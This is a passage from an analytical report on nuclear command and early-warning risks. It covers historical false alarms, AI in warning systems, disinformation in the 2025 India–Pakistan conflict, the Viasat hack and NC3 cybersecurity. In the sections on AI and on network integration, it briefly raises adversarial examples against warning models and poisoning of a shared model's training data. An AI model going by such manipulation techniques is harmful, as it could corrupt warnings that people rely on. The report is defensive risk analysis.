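According to Hart and Goldwater, the radars detect an intercontinental missile several minutes after the satellites do, and a missile from a nearby submarine may leave little time to confirm the satellite warning by radar.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether warning systems fail independently. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each raise a false alarm on 1% of days. If their errors are independent, both raise one on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose that a shared fault, such as a bug in a computer that handles both, causes a tenth of each system's false alarms. That fault makes both systems wrong on 0.1% of days. Their remaining errors coincide on another 0.008%, so both raise a false alarm on the same day about every two and a half years.

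Officers who did not know about the shared fault would trust the double alarm too much. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in 100,000 and both systems would certainly detect it. A double alarm would then mean a real attack about one time in 11 if the systems' errors were independent, but only about one time in 109 with the shared fault. In a severe crisis, an attack would be more likely to begin with, so the same false double alarm would be much more convincing.

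Real systems do better than this, because two alarms on the same day must also match in time and place. But a single fault can produce apparent agreement. In 1979, three command posts displayed the same attack because all three were showing the output of one computer. In 1980, the random twos gave each post a different missile count, which helped to expose the fault. A bug that sent the same plausible count to every post would have been harder to recognise.

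### What AI could improve

American officials want to use AI in this part of the command system. Saltini and colleagues report that Strategic Command's 2025 posture statement was the first to include a section on AI and NC3. In it, General Cotton called AI "central" to modernising the system, for processing sensor data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions. He also told the Senate that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted in Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025).

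According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections analysts might miss. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a suspicious heat signal with those from earlier launches, or detect odd patterns in a sensor's readings that point to a broken part.

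These uses address weaknesses in the warning systems. Software that took account of the sun's position might have rejected the false detections of 1983 before Petrov saw them. A trained classifier might not have, because the satellites had only just entered service and had collected little data on the autumn alignment. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia had since collected more than 15 years of data on such natural effects, the kind of record a classifier needs.

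An ordinary check that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it could have caught the 1980 fault without AI. A program trained to detect anomalies could also have flagged the jump in missile counts from 2 to 200, but it wasn't necessary. NORAD installed the simpler check afterwards, which was cheap and which engineers could test completely.

AI is also supposed to give leaders more time to think. In the American incidents, officers doubted the alarms within one to three minutes and formally dismissed the 1979 alarm in six to eight. Faster analysis might save some of those minutes, which would be most valuable if a submarine fired from close to the coast. On 3 June 1980, clearer procedures would have saved more time than faster analysis, because about 30 of the alert's 33 minutes came after officers had recognised the error.

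### One model for many sensors

In the example above, most double alarms come from the shared fault, so improving the sensors separately does little to prevent them. This weakens the best case for AI, which is that it will reduce false alarms from each sensor. A single AI model that processes data from both systems could even add a new shared fault.

Suppose AI cuts the false alarms of each of two warning systems from 1% of days to 0.2%. If the remaining errors are independent, the two systems will almost never give false alarms on the same day. But if half of each system's errors come from a flaw in a model both systems share, these double alarms become ten times more frequent than they were with the original, independent systems, even though each system gives only a fifth as many false alarms.

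| Arrangement | False alarms from each system | Both wrong on the same day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent systems | 1% of days | 0.01% | 27 years |
| A shared fault causes a tenth of alarms | 1% | 0.108% | 2.5 years |
| AI added, errors independent | 0.2% | 0.0004% | 685 years |
| AI added, half of errors from one shared model | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.7 years |

Testing the satellite and radar systems separately would reveal only the improvement from 1% to 0.2%. Finding the shared flaw would require testing them together on the same unusual events. Using different models for the two systems would help, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

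Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train models on test launches and simulations. The false attack of 1979 was a simulation designed to look like a Soviet strike, and a model trained on such simulations would probably have classified it as real with high confidence. A real attack might also look quite unlike the training examples, and a much smaller difference was enough to make the Air Force's experimental targeting program give wrong answers with high confidence.

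An enemy could also exploit the model, for instance with adversarial examples. Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray and erroneous data. An intruder who triggered several obvious false alarms might teach a crew to ignore the next one. Brown had the same concern about the accidental alarms of June 1980, and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real warning. A filter that suppresses false alarms must also avoid dismissing a real warning.

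Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is more worried about how errors spread between systems. A flawed model in an ordinary intelligence system might influence an assessment, which another model uses to rank threats. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. Saltini and colleagues describe a similar chain as a benefit. In their example, the warning system detects a new launch and passes it to the decision-support software, which helps to update the list of targets. A false detection would reach the strike options just as quickly through the same connections.

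Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its command system. This conflicts with the earlier judgement of Saltini and colleagues, and is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony unless "directly" excludes decision support. Shanahan sees possible benefits from AI in early warning and in checking compliance with arms control agreements, and little risk in using it for work on weapon safety. But he considers large language models too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence analysis, and wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

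### Trusting the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a nuclear crisis, when officers are short of time and under extreme stress. The June 1980 alarms were a rough test of this. Duty officers at SAC could see data on submarine-launched missiles both directly from the sensors and from NORAD's computer. The direct data showed no missiles, but the computer showed 200, and within two minutes SAC had crews starting their engines.

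The rules explain much of what looks like automation bias here. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, and SAC took such precautions even when it knew the data was ambiguous. On 6 June, everyone knew that the system had recently produced false missiles, and the crews still went to their aircraft. The officers did not have to believe the screen to follow these procedures, which required them to act in case it was right.

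SAC had a military reason for this rule. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 it kept them on the ground, where a surprise attack could destroy them while crews waited for a warning to be confirmed. Brown therefore argued that crews had to react to every warning, however unlikely.

Changing the rule was more effective than asking officers to be more sceptical. After June 1980, according to the NORAD briefing paper *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC was to raise its posture only after receiving either a sufficiently confident assessment from NORAD or data directly from the sensors. The same approach would suit AI. Officers could keep a direct view of the sensor data, and a model's warning alone would not be enough to move forces. This would slow the response to a real attack, and it works only if people can still make sense of the raw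 data, which may not be possible with hundreds of satellites.

Petrov, by contrast, rejected a strong computer warning although the protocol told him to rely on it, but expecting everyone to do the same would be unwise. Podvig concludes from the 1980 alarms that having a person in the loop guarantees little, because operators follow checklists, and no checklist let them report that the machine was behaving inexplicably. He also asks what would have happened if the display had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI instead of a few strange numbers. SAC could call NORAD to ask whether the missiles were real, but the call would have resolved little if NORAD did not know how its software had reached its assessment.

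American officials found these incidents more reassuring. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system had allowed human judgement to override a computer's mistakes, and Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They were right on the evidence of those nights, but relations with Moscow were not at breaking point and no Soviet missile test coincided with the false data. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if either of those circumstances had been different. The training launch of March 1980, which also led to a threat assessment conference, shows that such a coincidence was possible.

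The precautions could have caused alarm in Moscow too. After press reports of the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When a bomber crew starts its engines to survive an attack, the other side may think the crew is preparing to launch one. Monitoring software could report such signs before anyone had cancelled the original alarm. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert could set off Soviet alarms and start a chain reaction. One official would give no assurance that it couldn't, and said only that the Soviet system was hopefully as secure as the American one.

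## False reports in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

When India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, false reports spread mainly through social media and television, reaching millions of people, often before anyone had checked them. Just after the fighting ended, social media users claimed that Indian missiles had hit a Pakistani nuclear weapons store and caused a radiation leak. The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had instead arisen inside official systems, where officers could check them against other sensors.

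### Four days of fighting

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing them, which Pakistan denied. The fighting that followed was the worst between the two countries since 1999, according to *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025). *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, reconstructs the fighting from official statements, videos, debris and satellite images.

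Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft, and there is evidence for up to four. Over the next two nights, Indian air defences fired at waves of drones that Pakistan denied sending, and India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars. Before dawn on 10 May, India attacked at least 11 air bases, radars and other military sites, while Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

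### What the missiles hit

One of the bases India hit on 10 May was Nur Khan, near the capital, Islamabad. It shares a large military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which runs Pakistan's nuclear planning, but the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. Former Indian officers interviewed for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) said India had not been aiming at nuclear facilities. One added that hitting a target so close to them was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan.

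India also damaged the runway at Sargodha air base. The nearby Kirana Hills have underground facilities that analysts have long associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme, and rumours spread that India had hit them too. On 12 May, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti of the Indian Air Force denied it: "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there" (quoted in Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency*).

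At the end of May, the Stimson Center account called the evidence for a strike on the hills minimal. It consisted of false claims about radiation and ambiguous videos, at least one of them from another conflict. In July, Damien Symon, who analyses public satellite images, identified what he called the impact point in a Google Earth image taken in June. In September, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) said that residents' videos suggested at least one explosion at the site, which apparently damaged no infrastructure. It said the explosion might have been unintentional, because both governments played it down. This is weak evidence of an accident, since both governments might also have wanted to play down a deliberate strike.

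Something probably exploded in the Kirana Hills, but no public evidence shows that India was aiming at nuclear weapons or damaged any. The claim of a radiation leak was false. On 15 May, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that, based on the information available to it, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation (The Week, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA*, 2025). A missile could still have hit the hills, because an explosion on a hillside need not release radiation.

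### Old footage, video games and AI

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 social media posts about the conflict for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a paper for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank. They found that the most common technique on both sides was to reuse old or unrelated pictures. The table shows some of their examples.

| What the item supposedly showed | What it was |
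|---|---|
| A stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins after Indian strikes | AI-made image, 9.6 million views |
| Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat | AI-made video with a cloned voice |
| A Pakistani general admitting the loss of two jets | AI-made video |
| Pakistani jets shot down over India | Flight simulator footage, 2.2 million views |
| Indian strikes on Pakistan | Footage of bombing in Gaza, more than 727,000 views in one post |
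| An Indian naval attack on Karachi's port | Photograph of a naval drill in 2023 |
| A Pakistani attack on an Indian army base | Old video from Indonesia |
| Patients after a radiation leak in Pakistan | Hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic |
| A Pakistani government letter confirming the leak | Forged document, not known to be AI-made |

In these examples, the nuclear rumour relied on a forged letter and old photographs, not AI. But the stadium image had the most views in the table, and AI fakes may be harder to expose because fact-checkers can't disprove them by finding the original, as they can with a miscaptioned photograph.

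The researchers chose their search terms from topics that fact-checkers had already flagged, so their sample cannot show how much of everything posted about the conflict was false or AI-generated, but it is more useful for showing how false reports spread. Some Indian influencers treated posting as part of the war. The Jaipur Dialogues, an account with more than 460,000 followers on X, told them: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Indian television channels then presented some of these claims as breaking news, including that Pakistan's army chief had been arrested in a coup and that Indian forces had taken Islamabad. Several news outlets used the photograph of the 2023 naval drill to report an attack on Karachi, and Kiren Rijiju, a minister in the Indian government, shared it.

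Pakistani channels also broadcast invented stories with reused footage. During the conflict, Pakistan's government lifted its months-long ban on X, a move the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa described as a way to counter India's narrative.

The story of the radiation leak began spreading quickly around midnight on 12 May, when several prominent Indian accounts posted almost identical messages about a medical emergency in Pakistan. The Jaipur Dialogues circulated the forged letter. The Indian website OpIndia then published an article about the speculation, according to Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake*.

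Reports can also overstate what a genuine satellite image shows as it spreads. Symon had marked a point on a hillside in one such image. Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025) called the site a warhead depot, although a mark on a hillside cannot show what is stored beneath it. India TV's *Damien Symon, geo-intelligence expert, claims India targeted Pakistan's Kirana Hills* (2025) added that the strike was intentional, which the image could not show either.

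### How long corrections took

The forged letter was easy to doubt because, as Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) pointed out, it was marked both "confidential" and for "immediate release". Lead Stories was examining it by 13 May, the day after the campaign began, while the IAEA took two to three days to issue its statement.

Some false reports were corrected sooner. Several channels reported that Indian forces had killed a Pakistani terrorist in the Indian district of Poonch. Local police knew who the man was, so they could promptly reply that he was a resident who taught at a seminary and had died in cross-border shelling. The authorities who knew most about the Kirana Hills had reasons for secrecy, and Kristensen and colleagues published their cautious assessment four months later.

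Many corrections never reached the people who had seen the false report. Khan and colleagues examined 437 posts on X and found that only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. The stadium image still had none when their study came out in mid-May. RNZ (2025) reported that one deepfake, an AI-made video imitating a real person, appeared in mainstream news debates before anyone debunked it.

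### How close was a nuclear crisis?

The best-known warning about the conflict came from Matt Korda, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), he said that strikes on "nuclear-related military infrastructure" and third-party disinformation had together "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". Korda was judging what could have happened, and he did not identify any leader who had believed a false report.

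A year later, SIPRI said in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that India had attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, but that both sides had taken steps to avoid escalation. Korda and Kristensen both work with SIPRI, so its view of the bases is not independent of their September article.

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from India and Pakistan. Interviewees on both sides said that contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources were authentic. McClafferty says disinformation could accelerate inadvertent escalation, but found that such escalation did not occur. The two governments mostly escalated on purpose, believing they could keep the fighting conventional. McClafferty considers the strike on Nur Khan the most serious risk, because Pakistan could have taken it as a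 threat to destroy its nuclear command.

The strikes therefore seem to have been a greater danger than the disinformation. The radiation story spread two days after the ceasefire, too late to affect the fighting. The false reports of a coup and of the fall of Islamabad circulated during the conflict and were potentially more dangerous. Pakistan developed short-range nuclear weapons to deter an Indian invasion, and the capture of its capital would be the kind of emergency those weapons were meant for. But Pakistan's leaders could easily find out whether Indian troops were in Islamabad. Indian leaders would have had more trouble checking a report of a coup in Pakistan, and might have wondered who controlled its nuclear weapons.

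### Did leaders act on false reports?

There is no public evidence that anyone responsible for nuclear decisions acted on fabricated or miscaptioned material. Rijiju shared a false image, but he was the minister for parliamentary and minority affairs. Citing Khan and colleagues, Wan writes in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk* that disinformation campaigns are meant to push governments into more belligerent positions. Khan and colleagues took that point from an analysis by an Indian news site and a fact-checker. They measured posts and views, which cannot show how governments responded. The Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026) finds that AI plays a growing role in spreading false narratives, but the harm it describes is to communities and citizens.

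On the evening of 9 May, Pakistan time, US Vice President JD Vance rang India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a likely "dramatic escalation". American officials told CNN they had received alarming intelligence, and McClafferty cites a report that it concerned an Indian BrahMos cruise missile launched at Pakistan. The officials have not published this intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate it was, but neither account traces it to social media. Even a correct report of a BrahMos launch could have been alarming because, according to BusinessWorld, Pakistan believes the missile can carry a nuclear warhead, though India says it is conventional.

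The next morning, Pakistani officials told journalists that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. A few hours later the defence minister denied that any meeting was planned. India had just hit a base beside the country's nuclear planners, which could alone have prompted the announcement. The announcement may also have been an indirect request for foreign mediation, as an analyst told Reuters. Pakistan's foreign minister later said of the nuclear alarm, "There was no such concern."

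Wrong or misleading official statements probably influenced events more than the deepfakes did. Because Pakistan denied sending drones on the night of 7 May, its public took India's response the next morning as new aggression. According to the Stimson Center account, some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back. At about 1:45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that all landed in India. There is no sign that this happened. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have detected preparations for the real Indian strikes and misinterpreted them. If the second explanation is right, the most dangerous misreading in the conflict came from military sensors or intelligence.

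### Public sensors and short flight times

Commercial satellites have made it much harder for governments to misrepresent the results of an attack. India released satellite images of nine of the 11 sites it said it had hit on 10 May. Newspapers and independent analysts then used commercial images to confirm damage at most of the air bases India had named, but found nothing to support its claims about three radar sites. The images also showed no meaningful damage at the 15 Indian bases Pakistan claimed to have attacked. However, a drone with a small warhead may destroy a radar without leaving a mark visible from space.

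Major newspapers published their satellite analyses on 14 May, four days after the strikes, but a BrahMos missile, which flies at nearly 1 km per second, could cover 300 km in a little over five minutes. In that time, officers might see dozens of posts about an attack, with no time to have any of them properly checked. Reading the posts would also take some of their attention away from reports from radars and military units.

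Repetition can make a false report look confirmed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that India has hit a nuclear weapons store, and that a report of a hit is five times as likely to appear if it happened as if it didn't. One report raises the chance to about 5%. Four independent reports would raise it to about 86%, but if three of them are copies of the first, the chance should stay at about 5%. The accounts that posted about the radiation leak around midnight on 12 May could have looked like several independent witnesses until someone compared their wording. Software that summarises public posts for officers would need to trace each claim to its origin, which is difficult when users repost pictures without saying where they came from.

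The danger of a mistake depends partly on how a country stores its nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Pakistan has about 170 warheads, and a former head of its nuclear forces said in 2024 that it has no policy against using them first. A former weapons official said in 2013 that Pakistan keeps each weapon in several parts at different places and assembles them only at the last moment. If that is still true, Pakistan's leaders could check a report while the weapons were being assembled. But if they believed that India was destroying their stores, they might start assembling and dispersing the weapons at once, and India could take that as preparation for a nuclear strike.

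The two armies have a hotline that could help them correct false reports. According to India, it used the line on 7 May to explain that its strikes were limited to terrorist sites. At 8:45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan time, Pakistan's director of military operations tried to call his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting. They did not speak until 12:45 p.m. The calls that afternoon produced the ceasefire, but four hours would have been far too long to wait to correct a false report of an incoming missile.

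## The Viasat hack and the move to digital nuclear command

On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack cut off tens of thousands of customers of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also depends on satellites, ground stations and receivers, and the United States is replacing much of its old NC3 equipment with digital systems. The attack gives some idea of what an intruder could do to such systems, though a home broadband service is much easier to disrupt than a nuclear command network.

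### What the attack disabled

The disruption began at about 03:02 UTC, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). By about 05:00, tens of thousands of modems, including most of those that had been online in Ukraine, had dropped off the network and were not trying to reconnect. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The iiab.live encyclopedia article *Viasat hack* cites a Reuters report that the outage affected thousands of wind turbines made by Enercon. It also cites a European Union declaration on Russian cyber operations against Ukraine.

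The attack affected only one section of the network, which mainly served households. Government customers that Viasat managed directly kept their service. The attack did not damage the satellite or its ground stations, and Viasat found no sign that the intruders had reached customers' data. A factory reset could restore the disabled modems.

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days, but reconnecting customers took much longer. The company sold the service through distributors and did not usually deal with users itself. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Forrester (2022) reported in *Viasat* that the company's chairman, Mark Dankberg, acknowledged a month after the attack that some customers were still offline. Further attempts to interfere with the service continued into late March, but Viasat blocked them, according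 to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyberdefence centre.

Viasat believes the attackers wanted to interrupt the service, and they succeeded. The military effect is harder to judge. CCDCOE cites a Reuters headline about a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, but Ukraine went on commanding its forces, so it must have had other communication links.

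Skylogic, a subsidiary of Viasat's previous partner, Eutelsat, was running the affected section. Viasat had bought the KA-SAT business in April 2021, but Skylogic was still operating the ground network during the handover. Dankberg described this arrangement as one of the problems.

### Why NC3 is a different target

The attackers could disable so many KA-SAT modems at once because the modems were similar and on the same network. But American nuclear orders travel by several routes at the same time, so an attacker who disabled every satellite receiver would still have to stop the orders sent by radio. NC3 equipment is also secret and not for sale, so an attacker cannot buy a receiver to practise on.

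The attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network stopped communications but did not forge any. Sending a false nuclear order would be much harder, because codes protect both the orders and most of the weapons. The attack does not suggest that an intruder could launch a missile.

In other respects NC3 is more fragile than Viasat's network. Viasat took hours to largely stabilise its network and days to do so fully, but an intercontinental missile attack would leave only 15 to 30 minutes of warning. NC3 therefore cannot rely on quick repairs and needs backups that already work when the main system fails.

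Two features of the KA-SAT attack seem relevant to nuclear command. The attackers disabled equipment on the ground, so they didn't have to touch the satellite, which is hard to reach. The damage also spread far beyond Ukraine. A state that attacks a shared network in wartime may not be able to control, or even know, who else loses service.

### From analogue to digital

Most American nuclear systems date from the Cold War, and the government is modernising virtually all of them, according to Congress's auditors at the GAO. In NC3, this often means replacing analogue parts with digital ones.

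An analogue device does a fixed job through its wiring. It often has no software to alter and no connection to a wider network, so an intruder would have to reach the device itself. Engineers can update a digital replacement to do new jobs, but an intruder with the same access can change it too. Hays notes that older equipment reduces exposure to some modern cyberattacks, and is most concerned about the points where old and new systems meet. The software that translates between these systems has to handle formats that were never meant to be combined.

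Keeping the old equipment would not be safe either. It wears out, spare parts run short, and it can fail without an attack, as a faulty chip did in June 1980. Digital systems can also encrypt messages better and report their own faults. Modernisation probably reduces the risk of breakdown but increases the risk of intrusion, and nobody outside the government has the data to compare the two.

Old and new systems will have to work side by side for a long time. The Air Force is replacing its 50-year-old Minuteman III missiles with the new Sentinel, along with more than 600 silos, command bunkers and other facilities. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) describes Sentinel as software-intensive and years behind schedule. Its first flight has slipped to March 2028, and the Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. As of February 2026,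 the Air Force and its contractor had still not finalised the software design. That is bad for the schedule, but engineers can still change the design, which is much easier than correcting it once the missiles are in their silos.

The Air Force is giving its B-52 bombers new engines and radars so that they can continue to fly nuclear and conventional missions into the 2050s. In both programmes, it plans to carry out two key cybersecurity tests only after production has started, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Defence department guidance recommended doing these tests during development, because there is less time and money to fix flaws later. The Air Force argues that it needs the new equipment urgently and that its approach balances the risks. The GAO said the Air Force may discover flaws when they are expensive to correct, but did not report any in either programme.

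Warheads are changing more slowly. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains them, told the auditors that current warheads generally contain little information technology at risk because they are old. Those that enter service after 2030 may contain more (GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023)).

The government is also replacing some of the backups. The Navy's E-6B aircraft relay orders to submarines and serve as flying command posts that can launch land-based missiles if the ground centres fail. Their successor, the E-130J, will only relay orders, and in 2025 the military was still studying what should take over the command-post role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Using separate aircraft would make a single flaw less likely to disable both functions. But if the E-6B retired before both replacements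 were ready, the system would lose a backup while other parts of it were changing.

### Joining a wider network

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. At present, an analyst may have to read data from one system and type it into another, which officials call "swivel chair" analysis. CJADC2 is supposed to combine the data automatically. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) explains that CJADC2 is a concept that many separate projects are meant to support, not a single system.

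The plan includes nuclear command. Integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) was the fourth of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The paper says AI is central to the strategy's "make sense" part, in which software organises and analyses incoming information for commanders. The "combined" in the plan's name refers to allies, which are also supposed to join what The Watch (2026), a military magazine, calls a unified, connected network.

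A wider network can make nuclear command more resilient. If one satellite fails, another service's satellite might carry the message, and more sensors give officers more ways to check a warning. But each new member of the network adds equipment, staff and suppliers that someone could compromise, and the least secure member may be in another country.

How much this exposes NC3 depends on which way the data flows. If the nuclear warning system only sends data out, engineers can use a link that physically cannot carry anything back. Missile defence crews could then receive the warnings without giving an intruder a way in. Nuclear commanders who want information from the wider network need a link in the other direction, and someone has to check everything that arrives on it. An adversary might not have to break in if it could feed false information to a sensor the network relies on, or poison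 the data used to train a shared AI model.

Slow progress frustrates commanders, but it has probably limited the exposure so far, because an intruder cannot use connections that don't exist yet. Six years after the Pentagon started the effort, the services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation, without a common framework for measuring progress. The auditors also found that overly strict classification was hindering data sharing. They made three recommendations, all still open in mid-2026.

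The lack of a common framework is a security problem too. If each service designs its own links, it is hard to know all the paths into the nuclear part of the network. *GAO*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the Air Force had about 70% of the Pentagon's NC3 systems in 2017 and other organisations had the rest. The head of Strategic Command has led the whole enterprise since 2018, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities are still divided. He wants the government to make sure that the other aims of modernisation do not take priority over nuclear safety and control.

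### Factories and suppliers

Isolating a nuclear system from the internet does not protect it from parts tampered with before delivery. The NNSA relies on contractors to make or buy thousands of parts for the stockpile, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025). Their subcontractors may hold sensitive designs on their own computers.

In GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), auditors assessed the NNSA against six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously. They looked separately at three kinds of technology:

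| Where the technology is | What the auditors found in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Office and design computers | The NNSA followed four practices fully and two partly |
| Factory machines and building controls | The NNSA followed none fully |
| Technology in or touching weapons | The NNSA had acted on most practices but had no risk strategy specific to weapons |

Three of the seven contractors that ran the agency's sites did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. The agency disagreed, but could not show that it was checking whether they did so.

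The factory equipment was the biggest problem because there was so much of it. The NNSA estimated in 2023 that it might have hundreds of thousands of pieces, and it had only begun preparing to list them. It first asked each site to assess one. A compromised machine tool might produce faulty parts or halt production, though it would not let anyone launch a missile. Engineers would probably catch many faulty parts during inspection, but an intruder who could alter the machine might also try to alter the inspection data.

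The agency has since carried out all nine of the auditors' 2022 recommendations. It adopted a strategy for technology in weapons in September 2023, and a year later it issued rules requiring contractors to keep monitoring their subcontractors. This is progress, but mostly in rules and plans, which don't show how many machines are now secure.

### The 2025 breach at the NNSA

In July 2025, hackers got into the NNSA's network through a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a widely used program for sharing documents. The Energy Department's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed the breach, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). The agency was one of at least 100 victims. A spokesperson quoted by CPO Magazine said the hackers had affected only a limited number of systems, partly because the department kept much of its work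 on a different Microsoft service.

An anonymous source quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) said no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. Investigators were only a few days into their work, so this does not establish that the hackers took nothing.

Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaw since as early as 7 July, 11 days before it began to affect the Energy Department (Salem, 2025). The article's headline, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, goes further than Microsoft's statement, which named groups that were using the flaw against organisations in general. Microsoft was still investigating others, and any of the groups, named or not, might have entered the NNSA.

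The hackers entered an office network, which has no role in launching weapons. There is no public evidence that they reached a warhead, a missile or any part of NC3. Still, an intruder interested in nuclear command would probably start with an office network, because it can contain the names of staff and suppliers, delivery dates and maintenance plans, which would help someone prepare an attack on a better-protected system.

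### The chance of at least one opening

A system with many parts is likely to have a flaw somewhere, even if each part is very secure. Suppose NC3 has 200 components, and each has a 0.1% chance in a given year of having a flaw that an intruder could exploit. If the components are independent, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If each component has a 1% chance, the total rises to about 87%. With 250 components, which is closer to published estimates for the American system, the chances are about 22% and 92%.

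The percentages for each component are invented, and the number of components is somewhat arbitrary, since an aircraft might count as one component or as thousands. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that no realistic improvement in individual parts will keep every intruder out of a large system, so its designers must plan for some to get in.

It is also crude to assume that flaws in different components are independent, because many components may use the same chip or operating system. Suppose the 200 components came in ten batches of 20, and a flaw in one component meant a flaw in its whole batch. At 0.1% per batch, the yearly chance of any opening would fall from 18% to about 1%, but each opening would expose 20 components at once. The average number of exposed components would stay the same, at 0.2 a year. The rare large failure is much worse for a nuclear command system, because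 the system's backups can cope with losing one component but perhaps not with losing 20.

To disable a system that has isolated and duplicate paths, an attacker needs a flaw in every path. Suppose the 200 components form four separate routes for sending an order, with 50 components in each, and a flaw in any component is enough to block its route. To stop the order, the attacker needs at least one flaw on each of the four routes.

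| Yearly chance of a flaw in each component | At least one opening | Openings on all four routes | The same, if all routes also depend on one shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.0006% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 87% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

In the first row, adding one shared component makes a complete failure nearly 180 times more likely. That component might be a program that all four routes use to format messages, or a tool that updates their software. Connecting NC3 to a common data network or buying new equipment for every route from one supplier could easily introduce one. The old mixture of satellites, radios and aircraft is inefficient, but these systems share few components.

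Even if all four routes had openings, an intruder would still have to find them, reach the isolated parts, remain hidden and disable all four routes at the same time. Software updates might also remove the intruder's access before it was needed. These obstacles make a complete failure less likely than in the table, while shared suppliers and a determined opponent make it more likely.

### AI for attackers and defenders

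By late 2026, intruders had used AI in recent break-ins to American and Canadian systems, and NATO's defenders were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*. The tenfold spending rise in their headline suggests that the alliance takes the threat seriously, but it is little evidence of whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

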